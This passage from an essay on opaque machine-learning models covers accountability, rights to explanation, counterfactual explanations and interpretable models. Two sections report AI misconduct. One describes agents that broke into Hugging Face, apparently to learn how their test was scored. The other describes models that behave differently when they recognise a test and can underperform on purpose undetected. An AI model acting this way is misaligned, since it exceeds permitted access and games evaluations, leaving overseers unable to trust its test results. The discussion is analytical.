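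This defence is convincing for explanations that report a problem. If a transcript describes an attack, investigators can look for the attack in the server logs. If a map highlights snow, anyone can paste the wolf onto grass and run the classifier again. These explanations supply leads that can be checked separately, so some false leads do little harm. The defence is less convincing for an explanation that shows nothing wrong, because a network with no fault and a network whose fault the method can't detect produce the same clean result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that explanations can be useful without being the one true account, but points out that even showing a method is useful requires a comparison with random networks.

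The defence also assumes that the recipient of an explanation can check it. An engineer can rerun the loan model with a different income, but the applicant usually has only the bank's letter listing reasons, and cannot tell whether the model used them.

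## What accountability requires when a decision is opaque

An applicant who can't test the bank's reasons has to rely on the bank's accountability. Accountability requires somebody to answer for the decision, give reasons that others can challenge, and face consequences if those reasons are bad. People expect an account of what happened when something goes wrong, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that more complex systems make it harder to say who is responsible.

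Opacity does little to obscure who must answer for a decision, which is the first part of accountability. The bank is the lender no matter what computed its decision, and the law can hold it answerable. Many consequences also remain possible. A court can reverse a refusal or order compensation without understanding the network, just as it can make a manufacturer pay for an exploding bottle without finding out which worker made the mistake. Opacity interferes more with blame and punishment, because they usually depend on what a person knew or should have known.

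Opacity most affects the reasons an institution can give for a decision, though it doesn't affect all of them. A bank that uses an opaque model to screen applicants can still explain why it bought the model, what data went into training, how often the model is wrong and which groups it refuses most. People made the choices behind the model, and there should be records of them. But the bank may be unable to say why the model refused a particular applicant, which is usually what that applicant wants to know.

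### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is fairly to blame. He begins with ordinary objects. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible, because he knew how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally explode. A machine's operating manual similarly gives the operator control by describing what the machine will do, and responsibility passes to the operator along with that control.

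The argument about learning machines then has six premises:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between alternatives.
2. The programmer of a learning machine lacks this control, because they did not write its rule and cannot check it for errors.
3. The machine's surroundings go on shaping its behaviour after it leaves the factory.
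4. A machine that learns while it works has to make mistakes, because it learns by trying things out.
5. Often no operator can supervise the machine, because it has more information than they do, acts too fast, or works where experts are unavailable or too expensive.
6. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

If all this is right, no one will be responsible for some harms. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and the lift was working as designed.

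The third and fourth premises don't fit many current systems. A bank's network usually keeps the same weights while it is in use, so the bank can test the same rule it will apply. The second premise was also stronger in 2004, when Matthias wrote that nobody can look at the information stored inside a neural network. Researchers can now read some of that information, though seldom the whole rule.

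The main reply concerns the first premise. Developers and deployers (the organisations that put a system to use) may not control each output, but they choose to use a system whose behaviour they can't predict. They also choose where it runs, what it may do without approval and how much testing is enough. They are responsible for the results in the same way that a tiger's owner is responsible for a bite the owner couldn't predict.

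Matthias anticipated this reply. He accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but calls that a separate point and adds that there may have been no safer lift to sell. He also thinks statistics don't help, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best doesn't guarantee that any particular lift will. That dismissal seems too quick, since people regularly answer for the risks they take and need an error rate to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

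His own example of a machine that diagnoses lung cancer supports the reply. Its designers could not foresee any particular error, but they chose to accept more false alarms so that it would miss very few cancers. A patient who spent weeks in needless fear can ask them to justify that choice.

Some of the responsibility gap remains, because it would be unfair to blame developers for a rare failure if they tested carefully, gave clear warnings and took a reasonable risk. But Matthias himself points out that societies already deal with accidents that are nobody's fault by spreading the cost through taxes and insurance. People can have a duty to explain and compensate without being to blame, so his argument weakens the case for blame much more than the case for accountability.

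Matthias argues that putting a person in charge of the machine, the easy remedy suggested by the fifth premise, defeats the purpose when the machine is there to replace an absent expert. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns that the human operator can also become a "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that collapses to absorb a crash. The operator takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, while the companies that designed and ran it escape most of the blame.

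A fatal accident in Arizona in 2018 partly fits her description. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman crossing the road. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been streaming a television programme on a phone, so there were some grounds for blame. But federal investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine when they seldom have to intervene. A bank clerk who approves a network's refusals all day is in much the same position.

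### The right to an explanation in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people special rights over decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so human involvement can affect which rights apply. If such a decision has legal or similarly serious effects, Article 22 allows it only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. In the contract and consent cases, the person can contest the decision, give their own view and demand that a human intervene. Article 15 lets people subject to these decisions ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

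A lender could try to avoid these rules by having another company calculate the score. The EU's highest court largely blocked this in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. As Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, the score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. Article 22 therefore probably still applies when a clerk makes the final decision but almost always follows the score.

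Lawyers had long disputed whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears in its preamble, which is not binding by itself, but not in Article 22. The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency claimed trade secrecy, but an Austrian court ruled against it in 2019. The agency had told CK only that its method gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her actually showed very good credit.

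CK then had to go to court again to get the 2019 ruling enforced. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought the agency should hand over at least her data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check the answer, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires.

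In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a form that is concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how, even if the company's system is complex. The Court also ruled that if the Austrian court found that the result Dun & Bradstreet sent CK differed from the one that lost her the contract, the company had to explain why they differed.

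The ruling requires an explanation of what the company "actually applied" to be both faithful and short enough for an ordinary customer to follow. Both requirements are easy to meet for a short points table, but they may conflict for a deep network, because a printout of the network's arithmetic would be faithful but far too long.

The Court did not say what follows if a company cannot meet both requirements. If complexity is no excuse, the natural conclusion is that the company should not use that system for that decision. The Court did offer a way to avoid this, because the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have led to a different result. A company can find that out without understanding a network's inner workings.

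### Secret formulas

CK's problem was mostly secrecy. The expert could ask for "the mathematical formula" because one evidently existed, and a person who had it could have worked out her score. The Court held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the protected information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. It also held that EU law does not permit a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret.

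Eric Loomis, the defendant in the US case *State v. Loomis*, pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, and the judge sentenced him to six years in prison. Among other things, the judge mentioned his high risk scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy because the developer, Northpointe, would not reveal how it weighted the factors, but he lost.

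The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in 2016. It reasoned that he could check the answers and criminal records that went into the program, and that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. But it also ruled that a score may not determine a sentence, and that reports to judges must warn them that the developer keeps its method secret. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

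Loomis did not involve deep learning, though writers often cite it as an example of the black-box problem in AI. Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes its score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of a few items, such as age and history of violence, but doesn't give the weights. If Northpointe had published them, Loomis's lawyers could have recalculated the score by hand and argued about each item. Checking the inputs was a poor substitute, because a correct age can still have far too large a weight. The Austrian solution, in which a judge sees the secret, would have helped Loomis, but it would help much less with a deep network because the judge would receive millions of numbers that the company's own engineers can't interpret.

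### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds two duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's credit. Article 13 requires developers to design the system so that its deployers can interpret its output, and to supply instructions for use. Article 86 lets a person seriously affected by a decision demand that the deployer clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. As Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out, this right covers decisions that a human makes based on an AI system's output, which Article 22 of the GDPR may not. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

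Both articles were due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed Article 13, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 13 now applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

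Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended timetable, which keeps 2 August 2026 as the start date for everything it does not list separately, so on paper people have been able to use Article 86 since August.

It is doubtful how much loan applicants can do with the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act. The right only covers high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed to December 2027. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to a list of uses in an annex, which already exists and includes credit scoring.

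The bank's better argument comes from another amendment. If a high-risk system is already in use when the postponed rules begin, the Act applies to its operators only if they significantly change its design after that date. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 either way.) Deployers count as operators, so a bank that introduced its model this year could claim that Article 86 does not bind it now and may never bind it if the model stays the same. Until a court settles the matter, an applicant has a much stronger claim under the GDPR and the ruling in CK's case.

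### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders that refuse credit to state their specific reasons, or to tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The duty is the same whether a person or a program made the decision. Under the regulation that implements the act, a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

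According to the official commentary on the regulation, a lender should give the main reasons for its decision, and more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must be the factors the lender actually used, even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to repaying a loan. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may write "length of residence" without saying whether the residence was too short.

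In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said that these duties apply in full to complex algorithms and that a lender cannot defend itself by saying its model is too opaque to explain. The Bureau withdrew dozens of its guidance documents in 2025, but the duty to give reasons is in the statute, and only Congress can remove it.

The commentary also suggests that a lender using a scoring system can find the reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, then reporting the factors on which she fell furthest behind. This works well when each factor earns its own points. A neural network has no separate points for income, because the effect of income may depend on everything else on the form. Lenders can get something similar from an attribution method such as SHAP, but this raises the same problem as the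 three loan rules above.

An applicant with neither a steady income nor a clean record would get a letter listing the same two reasons under all three rules. Yet fixing one of these problems would be enough under one rule and would not help her under another. The letter would satisfy the requirement to give reasons, but she would not know from it what to do next.

### Counterfactual explanations

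In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a more useful kind of answer, called a counterfactual explanation. It describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision, such as "If your income had been €38,000, you would have received the loan." The Court of Justice later suggested a similar answer for CK.

Finding one is a search problem. The method looks for an altered application that gets the wanted result while staying as close as possible to the real one, by making this quantity small:

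λ × (model's output − wanted output)² + distance from the real application

A larger λ puts more emphasis on getting the wanted result. To measure distance, Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that input typically varies between people, then add up the scaled changes. With a neural network, the search can use gradients, as training does, but it adjusts the inputs and keeps the weights fixed.

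Suppose a bank lends when an applicant's income minus twice their debt is at least €20,000. An applicant with an income of €30,000 and debts of €9,000 scores €12,000, which is €8,000 short. Incomes at this bank typically vary by €10,000. The table shows two ways for her to qualify, and how far each is from her real application if debts typically vary by €4,000 or by €8,000.

| Change | Distance if debts vary by €4,000 | Distance if debts vary by €8,000 |
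|---|---|---|
| Income rises by €8,000, to €38,000 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Debt falls by €4,000, to €5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The method identifies a higher income as the change she needed in the first case and less debt in the second. Both statements are true in both cases, and neither her finances nor the bank's rule has changed. The advice differs only because other customers' debts vary more in the second case. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several counterfactuals for this sort of reason. This helps, but someone still has to choose which ones to show.

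A counterfactual is useful because anyone with access to the model can check it by entering the altered application. It states a fact about how the model maps inputs to outputs, and the bank can provide it without understanding the computation or publishing the model's weights.

For the same reason, a counterfactual doesn't show how the network computes its answer. The two nine-number networks for "exclusive or", for instance, have the same counterfactuals. A counterfactual also doesn't show why the bank chose its income threshold. If the bank required an income of €38,000 in her neighbourhood and €30,000 everywhere else, the statement about her income would still be correct. She would have grounds for a complaint but wouldn't know it unless somebody also tested what happens when only the postcode changes.

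The advice may fail in practice too. She might get the extra €8,000 by changing jobs, and then be refused because she has been in the new job for only a month. The bank might also retrain its model before she applies again. A counterfactual describes what would have happened to a slightly different application on the day of the decision, and it doesn't bind the bank afterwards unless the bank agrees to honour it. It may still be the best explanation available for someone who wants a loan, but it is less useful to someone who suspects that the rule itself is unfair.

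### Accounting for an AI agent's conduct afterwards

Someone can test a loan decision by varying its few inputs. But an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, can take thousands of steps in circumstances that are hard to recreate, so investigators start with records, as they would after a plane crash.

The largest public example so far is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. In August, OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their investigations. METR, which tests the abilities and risks of AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It concluded that their main aim seemed to be understanding how their test was scored, not stealing the answers.

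The investigators reached these conclusions without fully explaining the models' weights. Investigators can use logs to see which agents took part and what they did. The messages and written reasoning are the main evidence of what the agents were trying to achieve. Together, these records provide much of what accountability requires. OpenAI is plainly the organization that has to answer, and outsiders can question a detailed account.

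A log of an action is strong evidence that the action happened, whatever the model wrote about it. The account of the agents' aims is less certain, because models often leave real influences out of their written reasoning. The agents had also been reading one another's messages, so hundreds of transcripts that agree are weaker evidence than hundreds of independent witnesses would be. METR wrote that the attack "seemed" to have this motive, which is about as strong a claim as such evidence allows.

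The records are less useful for explaining why training produced models that would act this way. To find out, an investigator would have to compare versions of the model from different stages of training, or change its activations and see whether its behaviour in similar tests changed. Without that work, OpenAI can describe in detail what its agents did in July but might still not know which part of the model to change to prevent a repeat.

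## Whether testing or a simpler model can replace explanation

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still can't say exactly why lithium steadies a patient's mood. They rely on both drugs because trials and long use have shown what they do. Similar evidence may be enough to justify using a neural network without first finding the rule inside it. Another option is to use a model that people can read from the start.

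### The case for relying on a track record

The philosopher Alex John London made the comparison with medicine in 2019, arguing that theories about why a treatment works are often less reliable than the trials that show whether it works. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, because in theory this would stop the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that the theory was false. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". If a hospital chooses a readable system over a more accurate opaque one, some patients will go undiagnosed.

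Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, posed a similar choice on Twitter in 2020. A cancer patient must choose between an AI surgeon that cannot explain how it works but cures 90% of patients and a human surgeon who cures 80%. Hinton asked whether people would want the AI surgeon to be illegal.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) turn this intuition into a theory they call computational reliabilism. A doctor is justified in believing the output of a program that calculates chemotherapy doses, for example, if the program gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence for this can come from comparing its results with known answers and experiments, checking that they don't depend on a quirk of the model, looking at how earlier systems performed, and asking experts. They also doubt that explanation tools can provide this justification. A program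 that explains a black box is usually opaque too, so its user needs a reason to trust the explanation.

That objection is fair to saliency maps, but it doesn't apply to a counterfactual, which anyone with access to the model can check by running the model on it, or to a short list of rules that makes the decision itself. Durán and Jongsma are also inconsistent about transparency. They first say reliability does not require it, then later call it necessary but not sufficient.

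Testing can provide evidence of a system's reliability without any knowledge of how the system works. If it makes no serious error on 3,000 randomly chosen cases, there is good evidence that its rate of serious errors is below one in a thousand, since a system with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of that result. However, this evidence only covers cases chosen in the same way as the test cases, and not cases picked by an opponent, as the people who beat KataGo did.

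The argument works well for AlphaFold2, DeepMind's network for predicting protein shapes. The organisers of a scientific competition tested it on proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured but not yet published, which is close to how biologists use it. Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, argues that scientists can depend on AlphaFold2 because trustworthy researchers have tested its reliability, even if nobody understands everything the network learned.

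Durán and Jongsma accept that a reliable result does not by itself justify acting on it. Suppose an algorithm reliably identifies premature babies at risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups are putting safety first, and the algorithm's reliability doesn't determine which is right. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's argument compelling but still see reasons for fear. They begin with this gap between believing a result and acting on it.

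### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of dying, which could have helped hospitals decide whom to admit. A neural network did best. Verma and Gill (2021) report an AUC of 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. In other figures from the project, the network's lead was only about 0.02.

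The researchers decided not to use the neural network because a different model, which produced readable if-then rules, had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, explains that this pattern in the data was real because asthma patients went to hospital sooner and doctors treated them aggressively, often in intensive care. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, so a hospital that relied on the network might have sent home patients who badly needed treatment.

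Researchers normally check a model on held-out data, which are cases set aside before training. That check could not have exposed this error. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of asthma patients with pneumonia would die under ordinary care, and intensive care reduces this to 5%. The hospital's records show a death rate of 5% in both the training data and the held-out data. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs the 20% figure, but a model that predicts 20% has an average squared error of 0.07 on these patients and looks worse than a model that predicts 5%, which has an error of 0.0475.

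*Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) points out that the model therefore scores better on the test set if it learns the pattern. If the hospital then sends asthma patients home because of the prediction, they no longer get intensive care and the prediction stops being true.

The rule revealed the problem because doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Someone could also have found the problem in the neural network by changing "asthma" to "no asthma" in a patient's record and running the network again, but they would have had to suspect asthma first, and the researchers worried about patterns that nobody suspected.

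They were right to worry. Years later, Caruana's team trained a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, so a person can see the effect of age or asthma separately. Its curves showed that a history of chest pain or heart disease also lowered the predicted risk. The rule-based system had missed these patterns, but *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports the team's belief that the 1990s network had learned them too. With an additive model, doctors can correct a misleading curve by hand.

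London, however, thinks the model correctly predicted who would die under the care that hospitals already gave, and that the mistake would have been to use it for another purpose. Caruana agrees that it would be a good model for a health insurer. With detailed records of each patient's treatment, even a simple model would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. London would approve a system only for the exact task it was tested on, as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. He would also compare it with existing practice in a trial before hospitals adopted it.

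Such a trial might well have caught the error, because it would have tested what happens when doctors act on the predictions. But it would have done so only if enough asthma patients had died for someone to notice. London's remedy also requires someone to realise that the data are wrong for the question, and in this case people realised it because they could read the rule. They also needed to know already that asthma was dangerous, since otherwise they might have taken the rule for a discovery.

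Hinton's example avoids this difficulty because a cure rate directly measures what the patient wants. If a trial on similar patients established the 90% figure, she would have good reason to choose the AI surgeon. A risk score can be accurate and still lead to bad decisions, because its accuracy doesn't measure what happens to the people it is used on.

### Systems that can recognise a test

The pneumonia network would at least have worked the same way in the hospital as it did during the test. Some systems behave differently when they are tested. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the fixed routine of an official emissions test and turned up the pollution controls. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model could learn to behave differently in tests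 without anyone intending it.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models whether each of 1,000 transcripts came from a test or from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83 and the human comparison group reached 0.92, where guessing would score 0.5.

There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognize a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that models took fewer covert actions when their written reasoning treated the situation as a test than when it did not. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published the same month, reported that the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed internal activity connected with this recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

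By February 2026, this was making some tests hard to interpret. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that an early version of the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments. OpenAI later found that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to, could underperform on purpose without being detected, which raises a similar doubt about tests of ability.

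More testing does not solve this problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. Testers will see misbehaviour in about 1% of tests. Running ten times as many will make that estimate more precise, but the real rate will still be 10%. More realistic tests can help, but tests alone can't show that a model behaves the same way outside them, so some of the evidence has to come from monitoring the model after release or from looking inside it, as Anthropic did.

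### Opaque models in science

Scientists can sometimes use an opaque model without having to trust its output. The philosopher Eamon Duede distinguishes using such a model to find a hypothesis from using it to justify one. In 2021, mathematicians working with DeepMind trained a network to predict an algebraic property of knots (closed loops in space), called the signature, from their geometric properties, to see whether the two were related. Its accuracy of about 78% suggested a connection. The mathematicians found that three of the geometric quantities accounted for most of the network's success, used these to guess a formula, and corrected the formula when they found counterexamples. They then proved the corrected formula, and the proof's validity doesn't depend on the network.

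Krenn worries about cases such as a detector design that works for unknown reasons. These cases are harder to deal with because the machine's output is itself the result.

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to learning about the world from a model is a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent, rather than the model's opacity. She calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty. She supports her argument by comparing three networks that she considers equally opaque.

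| What the network predicts | Evidence for the link | What it can help people understand |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, from photographs of moles | Strong, because doctors already know that a mole's appearance indicates disease | Why certain moles need medical attention |
| Future illnesses, from medical records | Partial, because the records also reflect doctors' decisions about whom to test | How prediction is possible, and which patterns to investigate |
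| Sexual orientation, from dating-site photographs | Very weak, because grooming and photographic conventions affect the result | Not the causes of sexual orientation |

The pneumonia model fits her account well, since its predictions had no secure link to how much care a patient needed. But the link is often hard to judge without knowing what a network responds to. Doctors know that the appearance of a mole matters, but this doesn't show that the network is responding to the mole. Doctors tend to measure the moles that worry them, and in 2018 some of the researchers behind the melanoma network reported that it seemed more likely to classify a mole as cancerous if there was a ruler in the photograph.

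In *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), Beisbart asks when a scientist who uses a network to predict an event can also understand why it happened. The network must contain a correct explanation, and the scientist must have good grounds to accept it and be able to reason with it. Beisbart concludes that scientists usually lack this understanding because they don't know whether the network contains an explanation at all.

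Beisbart compares two ways to predict the weather. A conventional simulation may be too long for anyone to follow, but its programmers know that it contains the laws of fluid motion because they wrote them into it. A network trained on past weather may predict almost as well, but nobody knows whether anything in it corresponds to those laws. In another study, a network trained on the orbits of the planets did learn Newton's law of gravitation, but its designers had built in Newton's second and third laws of motion. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out".

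This is also his answer to Sullivan. Strong evidence that a network tracks real correlations does not make those correlations an explanation. He accepts Duede's point about discovery and agrees that scientists can learn which factors matter by running a model repeatedly with different inputs. In one example, a climate model built from many decision trees reproduced the observed warming only when its inputs included human influences. The method can mislead if the model leaves out a related cause. In the pneumonia data, changing a patient's record to show asthma lowers the predicted risk because the record doesn't include the treatment that usually follows.

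### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should stop trying to explain black boxes and use interpretable models instead. In a 2019 article, she gave an example using COMPAS, the program whose secret scores Eric Loomis challenged in Wisconsin. An algorithm that searches for the best short list of rules produced this one to predict whether a defendant would be arrested again within two years:

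1. If the defendant is a man aged 18–20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21–23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On records from Broward County, Florida, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS, though neither was very accurate. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) found that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time in the same county. The comparison shows that COMPAS's secrecy brought no gain in accuracy, but COMPAS also appears to be a fairly simple formula, so the result doesn't show that a four-line list can replace a deep network. The list isn't obviously fair either, since it predicts an arrest for every 18-year-old man whatever his record, but a defendant's lawyer can see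 that rule and object to it.

Rudin argues more generally that many models often fit the same data almost equally well, and that a large set of such models probably includes a simple one. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described how even very different models can fit equally well in this way. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. It is common when chance strongly affects the outcome, because no model can then predict much beyond the main regularities, and many models capture those.

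This is a reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists, and the search can take a lot of computing. The Rashomon effect also means that two models with the same overall accuracy can disagree about a particular defendant, so whether he gets bail may depend on which model the court bought.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Koch and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual trade-off, in which neural networks and large collections of decision trees predict better, while logistic regression and single trees are easier to read. Additive models often avoid this trade-off, and *Intelligible Machine Learning Models for HealthCare* describes a version that is often as accurate as the more complex models. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning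 methods on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off.

Sometimes a simpler model is enough. In 2018 a network with more than 13,000 adjustable numbers predicted where earthquake aftershocks would occur with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.58 for an existing theory. A year later, Mignan and Broccardo matched the network using logistic regression with two adjustable numbers.

Newer networks may bring back the trade-off. In 2025, Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that TabPFN, a transformer trained in advance on artificial tables, outperformed earlier methods on tables with up to 10,000 rows. A hospital or court would still need to compare TabPFN with a good readable model on its own data, because a lead on benchmark tables may be too small to matter for its decisions.

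A person using a model can also be more or less accurate than the model itself. Suppose an opaque model is right about 90 patients in 100 and a readable one about 88. If a doctor can catch and correct a third of the readable model's mistakes by checking its reasons, but none of the opaque model's, the doctor will make 92 correct decisions with the readable model and 90 with the opaque one. Reasons can also make the doctor less accurate, because a doctor may accept a wrong answer when the reason given for it is plausible.

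### Where no readable model is good enough

Most of Rudin's best evidence comes from tables in which people chose the columns. Columns such as "age" and "asthma" already mean something, so people have found many of the useful features before training starts. A single pixel in a photograph means almost nothing, and the effect of a stone on a Go board depends on the stones around it, so a model has to work out useful features from the raw input. No known readable model does this nearly as well as a deep network in Go, general image recognition or language. Programmers spent decades writing rules for Go without coming close to professional strength.

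As a compromise for images, Rudin and her colleagues published a network in 2019 that identifies a bird by finding parts of the photograph that resemble parts of birds in its training set. It was nearly as accurate as comparable ordinary networks. A person can follow the final step, in which the network adds up the similarity scores, but a deep network still calculates those scores, and that calculation is as hard to explain as before.

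Durán and Jongsma suspect that insisting on interpretable models would defeat the purpose of using AI. They may be right about images and language. For loans, bail and many medical risk scores, the evidence favours Rudin's case for interpretable models. A lender legally required to give reasons has a further incentive to try one first.

### Whether people get an easier standard

London's case for opaque medical systems rests partly on the claim that doctors are opaque too. In 2019, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argued more generally that people can't effectively inspect human decisions either, and that demanding more transparency from machines is a double standard. A judge explains a sentence by giving reasons, not by describing neurons, and they think a similar explanation should be enough from an algorithm.

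The reasons people give for their choices may not be the real ones. In a study Nisbett and Wilson published in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. London adds in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their own judgement and undervalue the statistical methods that often outperform it.

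Günther and Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that some situations justify a double standard, and they discussed automated transport in particular. The fatal Uber accident in Arizona shows why the kind of explanation people give each other may not be enough. Federal investigators found that the car had detected the woman more than five seconds before hitting her. Its software kept reclassifying her, for example from a vehicle to a bicycle. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. "It didn't expect her to cross" would have been a true explanation, but engineers could not have repaired the fault without knowing how the software tracked objects.

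People also have long experience of how other people go wrong. Hospitals limit doctors' shifts because tired doctors make mistakes, but Go players had no similar experience to warn them that KataGo would misjudge a large ring of stones. Doctors miss different things, so one may catch another's mistake, while a network can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that installs it.

Zerilli and colleagues are right that a machine's opacity is a poor reason to choose a worse human decision over a better machine one. But their argument is a weaker reason to accept the same explanations from people and machines. Patients accept a doctor's brief reasons partly because they know about the doctor's training and can ask for a second opinion. A network needs some other source of assurance. It is also easier to examine than a doctor, because researchers can run it a million times, change one word of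 the input or switch off a single unit.
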